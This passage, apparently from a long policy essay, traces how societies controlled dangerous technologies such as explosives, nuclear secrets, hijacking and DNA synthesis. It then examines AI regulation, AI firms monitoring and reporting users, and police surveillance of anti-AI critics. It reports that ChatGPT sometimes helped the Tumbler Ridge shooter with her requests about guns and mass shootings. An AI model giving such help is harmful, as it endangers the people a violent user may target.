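Sales records help investigators only if they can tell which sale a bomb's explosive came from. In the 1970s 3M developed taggants, microscopic plastic chips made of coloured layers whose order identified the explosive's manufacturer and batch. If enough chips survived an explosion, police could look up who had sold that batch and to whom.

The government paid for a trial in which manufacturers added taggants to some of their explosives. In 1979 the taggants helped investigators in Maryland trace the explosive used in a fatal truck bombing, and helped convict the bomber. Explosives companies and the National Rifle Association opposed making taggants compulsory. The companies feared that the additive could make their products unstable, and pointed to a 1979 explosion at an Arkansas plant handling tagged material. In 1980 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment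 reported that taggants would probably help the police, but that tests had found a problem with one gunpowder and one other explosive. Congress soon stopped paying for the work.

The debate over requiring tracers, or taggants, in explosives resumed after the Oklahoma City bombing. In 1998 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended against compulsory taggants for the time being. Switzerland has required them since 1980, so they are practical at least in a small market, but they can't help trace a bomb made from untagged ingredients.

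Governments agreed much more easily on a different additive, which helps dogs and machines detect plastic explosives before they go off. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Three years later, countries signed a convention requiring manufacturers to add a detectable chemical to plastic explosives. Plastic explosives had few makers and almost no private customers, so gun owners did not oppose the convention as they had opposed taggants.

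### Suspicious customers

The European Union has gone furthest in controlling the ingredients of explosives. Its *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) bars members of the public from buying or possessing certain chemicals above set concentrations. Member countries may license some exceptions. Before granting a licence, officials must consider why the applicant needs the chemical, where he will store it and whether he has a criminal record anywhere in the Union. Shops check the buyer's identity and write each purchase on the licence.

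Businesses can still buy these chemicals, but sellers must ask what they are for and judge whether the answer fits the customer's trade. Sellers must keep the details for 18 months, and the police may ask to see them. They must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, even if they refused the sale. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain the intended use, will not show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Online marketplaces have the same duty to report.

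In effect, the law now requires every seller to do what Whitehead's supplier did voluntarily in 1883. It also means that shop staff give the police information about customers who may have done nothing wrong. The reporting duty covers more chemicals than the ban does, and because bombers switch ingredients quickly, the European Commission can add others without a new law.

The European Union acknowledges in the regulation that its previous rules, from 2013, had not adequately kept these chemicals from criminals. It attributes this partly to countries' different licensing systems, which the new rules only partly replace. A harder problem is that many of the chemicals have ordinary uses, so a bomber can look like any other customer.

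### Nuclear material and nuclear secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled both the material that could fuel a bomb and the knowledge of how to use it. It gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all such material in the country. Private citizens lost little, because making the material took enormous plants, which the government already owned.

The control on knowledge was much more unusual. A government document normally becomes secret when an official classifies it. The Act instead created a category called restricted data, which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, unless the Commission released it. On its face, the rule applied even to a physicist who worked something out at home without seeing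 a government document. Revealing restricted data with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty.

Under the Act, the FBI had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone the Commission employed or allowed to see restricted data. Agents questioned neighbours and former employers and searched the Bureau's own files. J. Edgar Hoover had built those files to keep track of radicals, and a scientist could now lose his job because of what they contained about his friends. The caseload grew so large that in 1952 Congress moved most routine cases to the Civil Service Commission.

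The best-known person to lose a clearance was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1954 a board found him loyal but voted two to one to recommend against restoring his clearance, and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed. The charges concerned his past links with communists and his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. During the case the FBI listened to his telephone calls, including some with his lawyers, and passed what it learned to the Commission's chairman. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

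By then these checks had spread far beyond nuclear work. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower ordered security investigations throughout the federal government, and officials used them to dismiss thousands of gay employees. The atomic programme was only one cause, since President Harry Truman had begun a loyalty programme for federal workers in 1947.

The secrets got out anyway. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom the British had vetted, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb during the war, and the Soviets tested their own in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One concludes from the Soviet spying that even wartime levels of security would not keep key ideas from rivals for long. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen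 bomb whose author had relied on public sources and interviews. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

Controls on nuclear material have lasted much better than secrecy about bomb design. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, in large part because the fuel is hard to get. Fuchs could carry a design in his head, but a country needs a plant to enrich uranium. For this reason, writers who want controls on advanced AI chips compare the chips with nuclear fuel.

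### Hijackers and the departure gate

Airliners were easy to hijack in the 1960s because passengers could board without anyone checking what they carried. The economist William Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, published in 1978, counted hijackings and attempts:

| Period | US airliners | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–67 | 8 | 19 |
| 1968–72 | 124 | 174 |
| 1973–76 | 11 | 56 |

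Most of the early American hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from a plane with $200,000 and disappeared. Seventeen others tried to copy him and failed.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a task force in February 1969. Reighard and Dailey (1978), in *Task force deterrence of air piracy*, describe its system, which combined a behavioural profile with a metal detector. The profile was secret, but Landes reports that it included men who bought one-way tickets or paid in cash. Airlines screened only passengers who matched it until 5 January 1973, when they had to start screening everyone and searching all hand luggage. Koerner, in *The Year of the Skyjacker*, thinks the hijackers had left the government no choice, though he says the change turned airports into "miniature police states".

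Hijackings fell at once, but screening was not the only change. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to punish hijackers or send them back. American courts had begun to impose sentences averaging almost 30 years, and engineers had altered the rear doors that hijackers used to parachute out. Some people thought hijacking had simply been a fad.

Landes used quarterly figures to estimate how hijackings varied with the chance of being caught, the chance of going to prison and the length of the sentence. In 1968 police caught 15 per cent of hijackers within a year. That share reached 60 per cent in 1972 and 100 per cent from 1973. He estimated that if the share had been 80 per cent throughout 1968–72, instead of averaging 45 per cent, the United States would have had 68 to 78 fewer hijackings, a drop of more than half.

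To test the theory that hijacking was a fad, he used the number of hijackings abroad to measure the fad. Half as many hijackings abroad would have meant only 19 to 23 fewer in the United States. If American deterrence and the fad had merely coincided, deterrence should also have explained the number of hijackings abroad, but he found that it did not.

This is good evidence that the risk of capture mattered, but it doesn't isolate the effect of screening, because screening began only six weeks before the agreement with Cuba. The raw number of hijackings per year fell by about 90 per cent in the United States and 60 per cent elsewhere, so something reduced them everywhere, and something else probably added to the fall in the United States.

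Screening was expensive. In an earlier version of the study, *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, Landes (1977) estimated that it added $194 million in costs over four years, not counting passengers' time. That was $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking deterred, which implies that screening deterred roughly 21 to 60 hijackings.

Airport screening may have deterred only some kinds of hijacker. In *Testing a rational choice model* (2005), Dugan, LaFree and Piquero found that security policies reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but had no significant effect on those by terrorists. The September 11 hijackers passed through airport screening, partly because the rules allowed short knives on board.

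After that, officials paid more attention to who passengers were. The government's no-fly list had 16 names on the day of the attacks and about 81,000 in 2016, nearly all of them foreigners. The government now checks the name and birth date of everyone who flies within, to or from the United States. Several Muslim men have alleged that FBI agents kept them on the list for refusing to become informers, and in 2020 the Supreme Court let them sue the agents for damages. If they are right, this was function creep, because the agents used a list meant to protect flights to recruit informers.

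### Pathogens before and after the anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress then ordered new rules. From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving any of about three dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, but they did not have to register if they only kept stocks they already had.

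In autumn 2001, somebody posted anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. When investigators looked for the source, they had no complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax. Congress then banned several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, from possessing anthrax and other listed pathogens. In 2002 it required every laboratory that held them to register, and required the FBI to check everyone with access.

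The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel said in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, almost any licensing system would have approved the attacker. Rules that took effect in 2013 therefore require laboratories to keep assessing whether staff who handle the most dangerous agents are suitable.

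Registration also misses anyone who does not apply. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* (2026) describes a California laboratory where officials found infectious agents it had no licence to hold.

The controls now cover the purpose of research as well as stored samples. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), a policy issued in July 2026 bans federal funding for experiments likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but institutions that receive federal money must now assess all their life-sciences research, including work that nobody considers risky.

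### Screening orders for DNA

A list of laboratories is less useful if someone can build a virus without getting a sample from one of them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history with the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Companies now make DNA to order. Those that screen their orders compare each one with known pathogens and toxins, and check the customer if they find a match.

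For years this screening was voluntary. The large companies agreed common standards, and the US government issued guidance in 2010 (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). In 2024 the government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screened. That covered a large part of the market, because about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money, according to estimates cited in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a stricter replacement within three months.

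The new US policy on DNA screening arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers must buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen all but the shortest orders and keep records for at least eight years. Reports of flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. New machines must not print a sequence unless an approved screening system has authorised it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

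The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting in *Science*, quotes the bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the move to mandatory checks but doubts that the standards agency responsible will have enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder but considers some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it does not cover machines laboratories already own, or other ways of altering DNA.

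Unusually, companies that make synthetic DNA want a stricter law. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who has such a company, writes that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, while a rival that skips it may win the sale. His company would benefit if its rivals had to bear the same cost, but he could still be right about the incentive. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could also favour large companies that can afford to comply.

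GEN's *Open Letter*, published on 3 June 2026, called for mandatory screening. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The signatories argue that controlling the materials is more important because AI may give more people the knowledge to make a biological weapon. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private customers, but neither had become law by mid-November.

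American rules can reach some foreign companies because, by Mehta and Hopkins's figures, buyers in the United States make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's DNA purchases. The European Union is considering a mandatory system with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue, while Britain has only voluntary guidance. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China and warns that customers could take their orders to countries with looser rules.

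### What made an access point work

Controls were strongest where there were few points of access to guard and no easy way around them. Nuclear fuel had a single legal owner in 1946. Hijackers had to board the airliner, and an airport had a limited number of gates. By contrast, a bomber who could not buy dynamite could buy fertiliser from any of thousands of farm suppliers. Synthetic DNA falls in between, because most buyers still depend on specialist companies, but each benchtop machine that makes DNA adds another source to control.

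Large facilities and purchases helped the authorities detect weapons-making only when they were unusual. A uranium enrichment plant is hard to hide, and a decorator who orders a great deal of glycerine attracts attention, but a farmer who buys a tonne of fertiliser does not. Quantity matters little with pathogens, because someone who steals a sample can grow more.

The controls usually burdened people who posed no danger, and their ability to resist depended partly on how well they were organised. Gun owners helped to defeat proposals to require taggants in explosives and won a larger exemption for black powder. Air passengers were far more numerous but had no comparable lobby, and each lost only a few minutes at a time. Scientists who needed a security clearance had the least bargaining power, because a refusal could end their careers.

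Controls on nuclear secrets, pathogens and air travel also show how restricting dangerous things leads to checking people. Locks keep outsiders out, but Fuchs and, if the FBI was right, Ivins misused access they had been given. To guard against insiders, officials have to investigate everyone who asks for access and keep watching those who receive it. If few people need access, this is still much narrower than collecting a whole country's telephone records. Airport screening is broader, covering more than two million people in the United States on a typical day.

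## Who is monitored over AI: developers, users and critics

Training one of the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can afford, so a government that wants to control AI at the point of access starts with those companies. But hundreds of millions of people use the finished models, and companies and police have also begun to monitor some of these users, along with people who object to AI altogether.

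### Developers

The European Union has the strongest binding rules. Its AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers must document how they built their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine models, and order companies to restrict them or take them off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

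In the United States, the binding rules written for AI developers come from the states. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents, and Illinois has passed a law requiring audits. The federal government has mostly relied on promises. In June, President Trump ordered a scheme for officials to examine new models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

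On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out the four layers of control they promised:

- monitoring models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and making sure that they do not hack into other systems
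- an internal team to check that this monitoring works
- outside auditors to check it again
- an independent committee of the company's board to read the audits and see that managers fix any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. The vice president presented this as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

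By December the accord had deadlines but still no penalties. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date. Since each company hires its own auditor, much depends on whether the auditor is willing to tell anyone but the client about a failure.

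The main federal power to compel answers is much older than AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies amid a run of security breaches by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The law firm Baker Botts expects the Commission to make executives testify and produce documents.

Other proposals would track AI chips or cloud customers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips sold abroad to have a way of confirming their location. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train powerful models. This would create records even about foreign customers who only want to host a website.

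### What AI companies report about their users

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses software and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. The reviewers can close an account, and in rare cases the company tells the police. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might report threats to others but was not referring users who talked about harming themselves, because those conversations are private (quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*). The current rule, in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, is to notify the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

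Police can also ask for records. OpenAI (2026) says in a policy for government agencies that it discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for account content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies. These figures exclude cases that OpenAI referred to the police on its own initiative.

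### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot dead her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then drove to the secondary school, where she killed five children and a member of staff before killing herself.

OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained that software had detected the account in June 2025 and that reviewers had considered referring it to the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. Van Rootselaar also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

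She continued to discuss guns and mass shootings with ChatGPT until the month of the attack, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), whose reporter reviewed part of her chat history. The chatbot sometimes refused her requests and sometimes helped. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

Accounts differ on how close OpenAI came to calling the police in June 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some worried employees had urged the company to call them. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the review team had recommended a referral and that the company's leaders had refused. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that no court has tested this claim. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and their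 families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

O'Leary conceded that OpenAI would report the same account under its newer criteria, which can be met even if a user never mentions a target, a method and a time. She wrote that the company had worked with outside experts on these criteria "several months ago". If so, the more flexible criteria were probably in force before the shooting, but nobody had gone back and applied them to the account, which was banned in June. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect but did not get an answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*).

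The province's lawyers argue that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings. They may be right, but the police already knew about Van Rootselaar. They had visited the family home several times over her mental health, and had once removed guns and later returned them. At least one service besides ChatGPT also carried evidence. In October the FBI arrested a resident of Bellingham, Washington, who is accused of giving her advice and money and of talking to her daily in private messages on Discord, a chat service. The accused has pleaded not guilty.

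### Canada's two bills

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team two weeks after the shooting and threatened to legislate if the company did not quickly improve its procedures, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted a national minimum threshold for reporting users to the police, because Canadian privacy law did not require companies to report anyone. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned law on harmful online content.

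The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia had asked for a duty to report violent content to the police, but the bill doesn't include one. The culture minister told the province that guidelines would deal with reporting instead (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

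Constitutional law may be one reason for caution. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official analysis of the bill's effects on rights, lists free expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights at stake. A Canadian law that authorises a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary, and a duty to pass private conversations to the police would probably have to meet the same standard.

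Bill C-34 was still before a House of Commons committee on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). By then Eby's party had lost power in British Columbia. His departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the incoming government to continue the lawsuit and press for changes to the criminal law, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

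A second Canadian bill, which is not specific to AI, would expand surveillance power much further. According to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026), it would make electronic service providers keep more records of their customers' communications and make it easier for police and intelligence officers to get those records, in some cases without a warrant. The House of Commons has approved it, and the Senate proposed amendments on 25 November. The government defends the bill by citing an ordinary crime, a wave of extortion threats sent over WhatsApp, whereas the school shooting led to the first bill, on companies' duties.

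A duty to report users would have to define what companies must report. American law already requires them to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. That material is illegal in itself, but a conversation about a shooting may come from a novelist, a frightened teenager or someone planning to kill, and a reviewer has only the text to judge by.

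Even a very accurate filter would flag many innocent people. If 500 million people used a chatbot and the filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them, reviewers would have 50,000 mistaken cases. If the law punished a company for failing to report a killer but not for reporting a harmless user, such as a novelist, the company would have good reason to send most flagged cases to the police, who would then have to find the few serious threats among them.

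### Attacks on supporters of AI

On 6 April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a local data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Gibson and his young son were at home. Four days later a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's offices and threatened to burn them down. Police arrested a 20-year-old, and prosecutors said he had been carrying a document that attacked AI and listed executives' names. Neither attack injured anyone.

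American police had begun to look for this kind of violence before it happened. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a bulletin on data centres sent out in December 2025 by a fusion centre in Philadelphia, an office through which federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. The centre's analysts thought that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centres, but acknowledged having no specific information about plans to do so in the Philadelphia area. Their evidence included a social media user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the war against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*.

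In May 2026 *WIRED* published an investigation by Daniel Boguslaw into how widely agencies were doing this. It drew on over 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. Some reports used the term "anti-tech violent extremism", which Boguslaw could not find in any public document from either federal agency. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) quotes a New York intelligence bureau that feared rapid adoption of AI could lead to large protests that "devolve into civil unrest". A center in northern Virginia listed observing and photographing data centres as suspicious activity. Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site that summarised the documents, adds that fusion centers were monitoring lawful gatherings, including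 protests against data centres and against Elon Musk's role in government.

### Threats and protests

The agencies argue that some opponents of AI are violent, as the April attacks showed. Attackers sometimes announce their intentions online, and officers do not need a warrant to read public posts. The national standard for suspicious-activity reports had included photography for years before it was applied to data centres, and is supposed to cover only photography that suggests someone is planning a crime.

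The Philadelphia bulletin gives this case limited support. Its warning of violence proved right, but it focused on data centres near Philadelphia, while the attackers went to two private homes in other states. Nothing reported from the bulletin would have helped police find either man.

Civil-liberties lawyers object to treating protest as a warning sign. The bulletin listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning constitutionally protected speech and assembly, as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told *WIRED* that suspicious-activity reports are "incredibly unreliable" and let officers see what they want to see. He worries that the new label could cover ordinary people who lawfully oppose the AI industry.

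Reynolds's objection is strong because opposition to data centres is common. Very few people who protest against them will ever attack one, so an officer learns almost nothing about who is dangerous from seeing who attends a protest. The label also groups people by what they oppose rather than what they have done. Pennsylvania has made this mistake before, and its governor apologised in 2010 after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on activists, including opponents of gas drilling. The published accounts of the new documents describe watching and record-keeping, not the sabotage that the FBI practised under COINTELPRO.

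AI companies are also gathering information about their opponents. In *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was building a system to follow anti-AI activism. A company has obvious reasons to watch for threats to its staff, particularly after the attack on Altman's house. It is harder to decide what information the company and the police should be allowed to share with each other.

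Boguslaw (2026) argues in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that this exchange would increase if the government designated AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and nuclear plants. Industry groups want the designation, which would let companies and federal agencies share more information about Americans. His sources expect the main result to be more surveillance of the industry's critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation called for the designation in August on different grounds, arguing that so many critical industries now depend on AI that it has become a category of its own. The group also campaigns for tighter rules on AI companies, so it is unlikely to want the designation as a way to silence their critics, but officials could use the power to share information whatever its supporters had intended.

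### AI and the cost of reading records

Governments have often collected more than they could read. In the last years of SHAMROCK, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. At one minute each, that is 2,500 hours of reading, or full-time work for about 15 people. If each telegram had 100 words, a month's telegrams would be about 20 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At a dollar per million tokens, which is within the range AI companies charge, a model could read them all for about $20.

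AI makes records easier to search as well as cheaper to read. J. Edgar Hoover's clerks could find a radical quickly only if somebody had already made a card for him. A language model can search by meaning, so an official could ask for everyone who had expressed sympathy with a strike, even if nobody had indexed the files for that. It can also search recorded calls this way once software has transcribed them. This increases the investigative capacity of an agency that lawfully holds the records, and the agency may not need any new surveillance power to use it.

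AI makes it easier to read large numbers of posts, but that does not make the conclusions reliable. Philadelphia's analysts read a fairly small number of posts and still counted references to a novel as signs of possible terrorism. A model that made the same mistake across millions of posts would wrongly flag far more people as suspects, and human investigators would still have to check them.

Much of the material is for sale. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it bought such data. Its own rules required staff to get permission before searching the American part, and it said they had received permission five times in two and a half years.

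### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The use of AI on such records was one of two issues in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department early in 2026. The department was already using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, but Anthropic would not allow it to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on a contract that permitted all lawful uses.

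Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI can combine these records, each of which may reveal little, into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it, but that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. He has a serious democratic argument, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a software firm. But his assurance did not address Amodei's concern about analysis that the law allows, which a contract permitting every lawful use would not prevent.

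On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using commercially bought data. The department had refused Anthropic a similar limit, although OpenAI's clause was tied to existing law and so left more room for argument.

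Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for publicly disagreeing with it. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law, but agreed to hear that case quickly. Neither ruling was a final judgment. Both concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither decided whether agencies may use AI to analyse purchased records about Americans in bulk.

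## Whether technology caused the new powers, and whether they lasted and worked

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin set out a theory of which technologies lead to political violence in her book *Power to the People* (2020). Her *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* gives a short version. During a closed technological revolution, governments and scientific elites can keep inventions such as radar and nuclear weapons to themselves, because these are secret, expensive and hard to develop. During an open one, anybody can buy a new technology, copy it and find new uses for it. Cronin thinks the last open revolution came at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the present one began around 1993, when the US government deliberately shared technologies it had paid to develop.

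### Dynamite and the AK-47

Hammes (2020), reviewing Cronin's book in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, reports Cronin's finding that attackers want weapons that are cheap, simple, effective, and easy to get, carry and hide. It also helps if a weapon suits many situations, works well with other new technologies, has symbolic force and can be used in unexpected ways. Attackers do not need better weapons than an army has. Dynamite fits this description well. Rivals soon copied Nobel's product, and governments hesitated to restrict it because railways and mines depended on it.

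Cronin collected data on 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. That suggests supply mattered, but a circle with a 150-mile radius covers about 70,000 square miles, an area larger than England. Manufacturers also had reason to build near mines and industrial cities, where strikes and bitter disputes took place. The figure would be more persuasive alongside the share of the population that lived inside those circles.

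Her other main case is the AK-47, a light and reliable Soviet rifle. She cites figures showing that rebels won 34.9 per cent of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950, and she thinks the rifle is one important reason. But colonial empires were collapsing in those years, which would have helped rebels whatever weapons they carried. The rifle also fits her theory less well than dynamite does, because states deliberately made it widely available. Stalin kept it secret, but later Soviet leaders exported it and allied governments built factories to produce it.

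Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-14*, admire Cronin's history but question the theory. Deborah Avant asks why Cronin chose these two weapons. She also objects that Cronin, by contrasting order with anarchy, pays too little attention to what technology does for abusive governments. Jennifer Spindel asks why certain ideologies attracted violent followers when they did, since the same tools were available to everyone. She adds that Nobel collected no information on who used his dynamite, whereas a Chinese company's drones sent it their location at every launch.

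Cronin replied that she never meant to study a random sample of weapons. She wanted to know why two of them had an outsized effect when better ones did not, and she examined explosives that failed to catch on, including guncotton and gelignite. She added that the book condemns state abuses such as the Palmer raids, though its subject is attackers who do not work for a state.

That last point limits how much her theory can explain here. Her theory is about violence, and an account of surveillance must also explain how the violence led to the government's response.

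### Knives, revolvers and arsenic

Several responses to anarchism followed killings without explosives. France passed its third law against anarchists a month after Caserio stabbed President Carnot. Italy called the Rome conference after Lucheni killed Empress Elisabeth with a sharpened file. Czolgosz shot McKinley with a revolver, a type of weapon that had been on sale for more than sixty years.

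A defender of the theory could answer that, after a decade of dynamite attacks, governments saw each stabbing as part of a campaign. The Rome protocol supports this, because the delegates were meeting over a fatal stabbing with a file but promised laws against possessing explosives. So dynamite probably increased the fear, but an earlier American murder suggests that something else mattered more.

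In July 1881 Charles Guiteau shot President James Garfield with a revolver. Guiteau had wanted a government job, so Congress reformed how the government hired people. It did not give presidents a permanent guard. Twenty years later Leon Czolgosz killed President William McKinley with the same kind of weapon, and Congress barred anarchists from the country. The main difference was that Czolgosz called himself an anarchist, which gave officials a movement to blame.

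Other dangerous technologies led to little surveillance. After a series of poisonings, Parliament passed an Act in 1851 that made shopkeepers record everyone who bought arsenic, but it did not create detectives to watch possible poisoners. Guns kill more than 40,000 Americans a year, counting suicides, yet since 1986 federal law has forbidden the government to set up a general register of gun owners. Gun owners are well organised, and they also opposed taggants.

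### The missing cases

Histories of surveillance concentrate on periods when surveillance grew, which can make new weapons look like a stronger cause of that growth than they were. To find out how often a new weapon led to more surveillance, a historian must also look for cases where it did not. Suppose a historian finds twenty periods of growth, and attackers had just adopted a new technology in fifteen of them. If attackers adopted a hundred new technologies over the same years, and governments met the other eighty-five with a safety rule or nothing at all, then a new weapon led to more surveillance only 15 per cent of the time.

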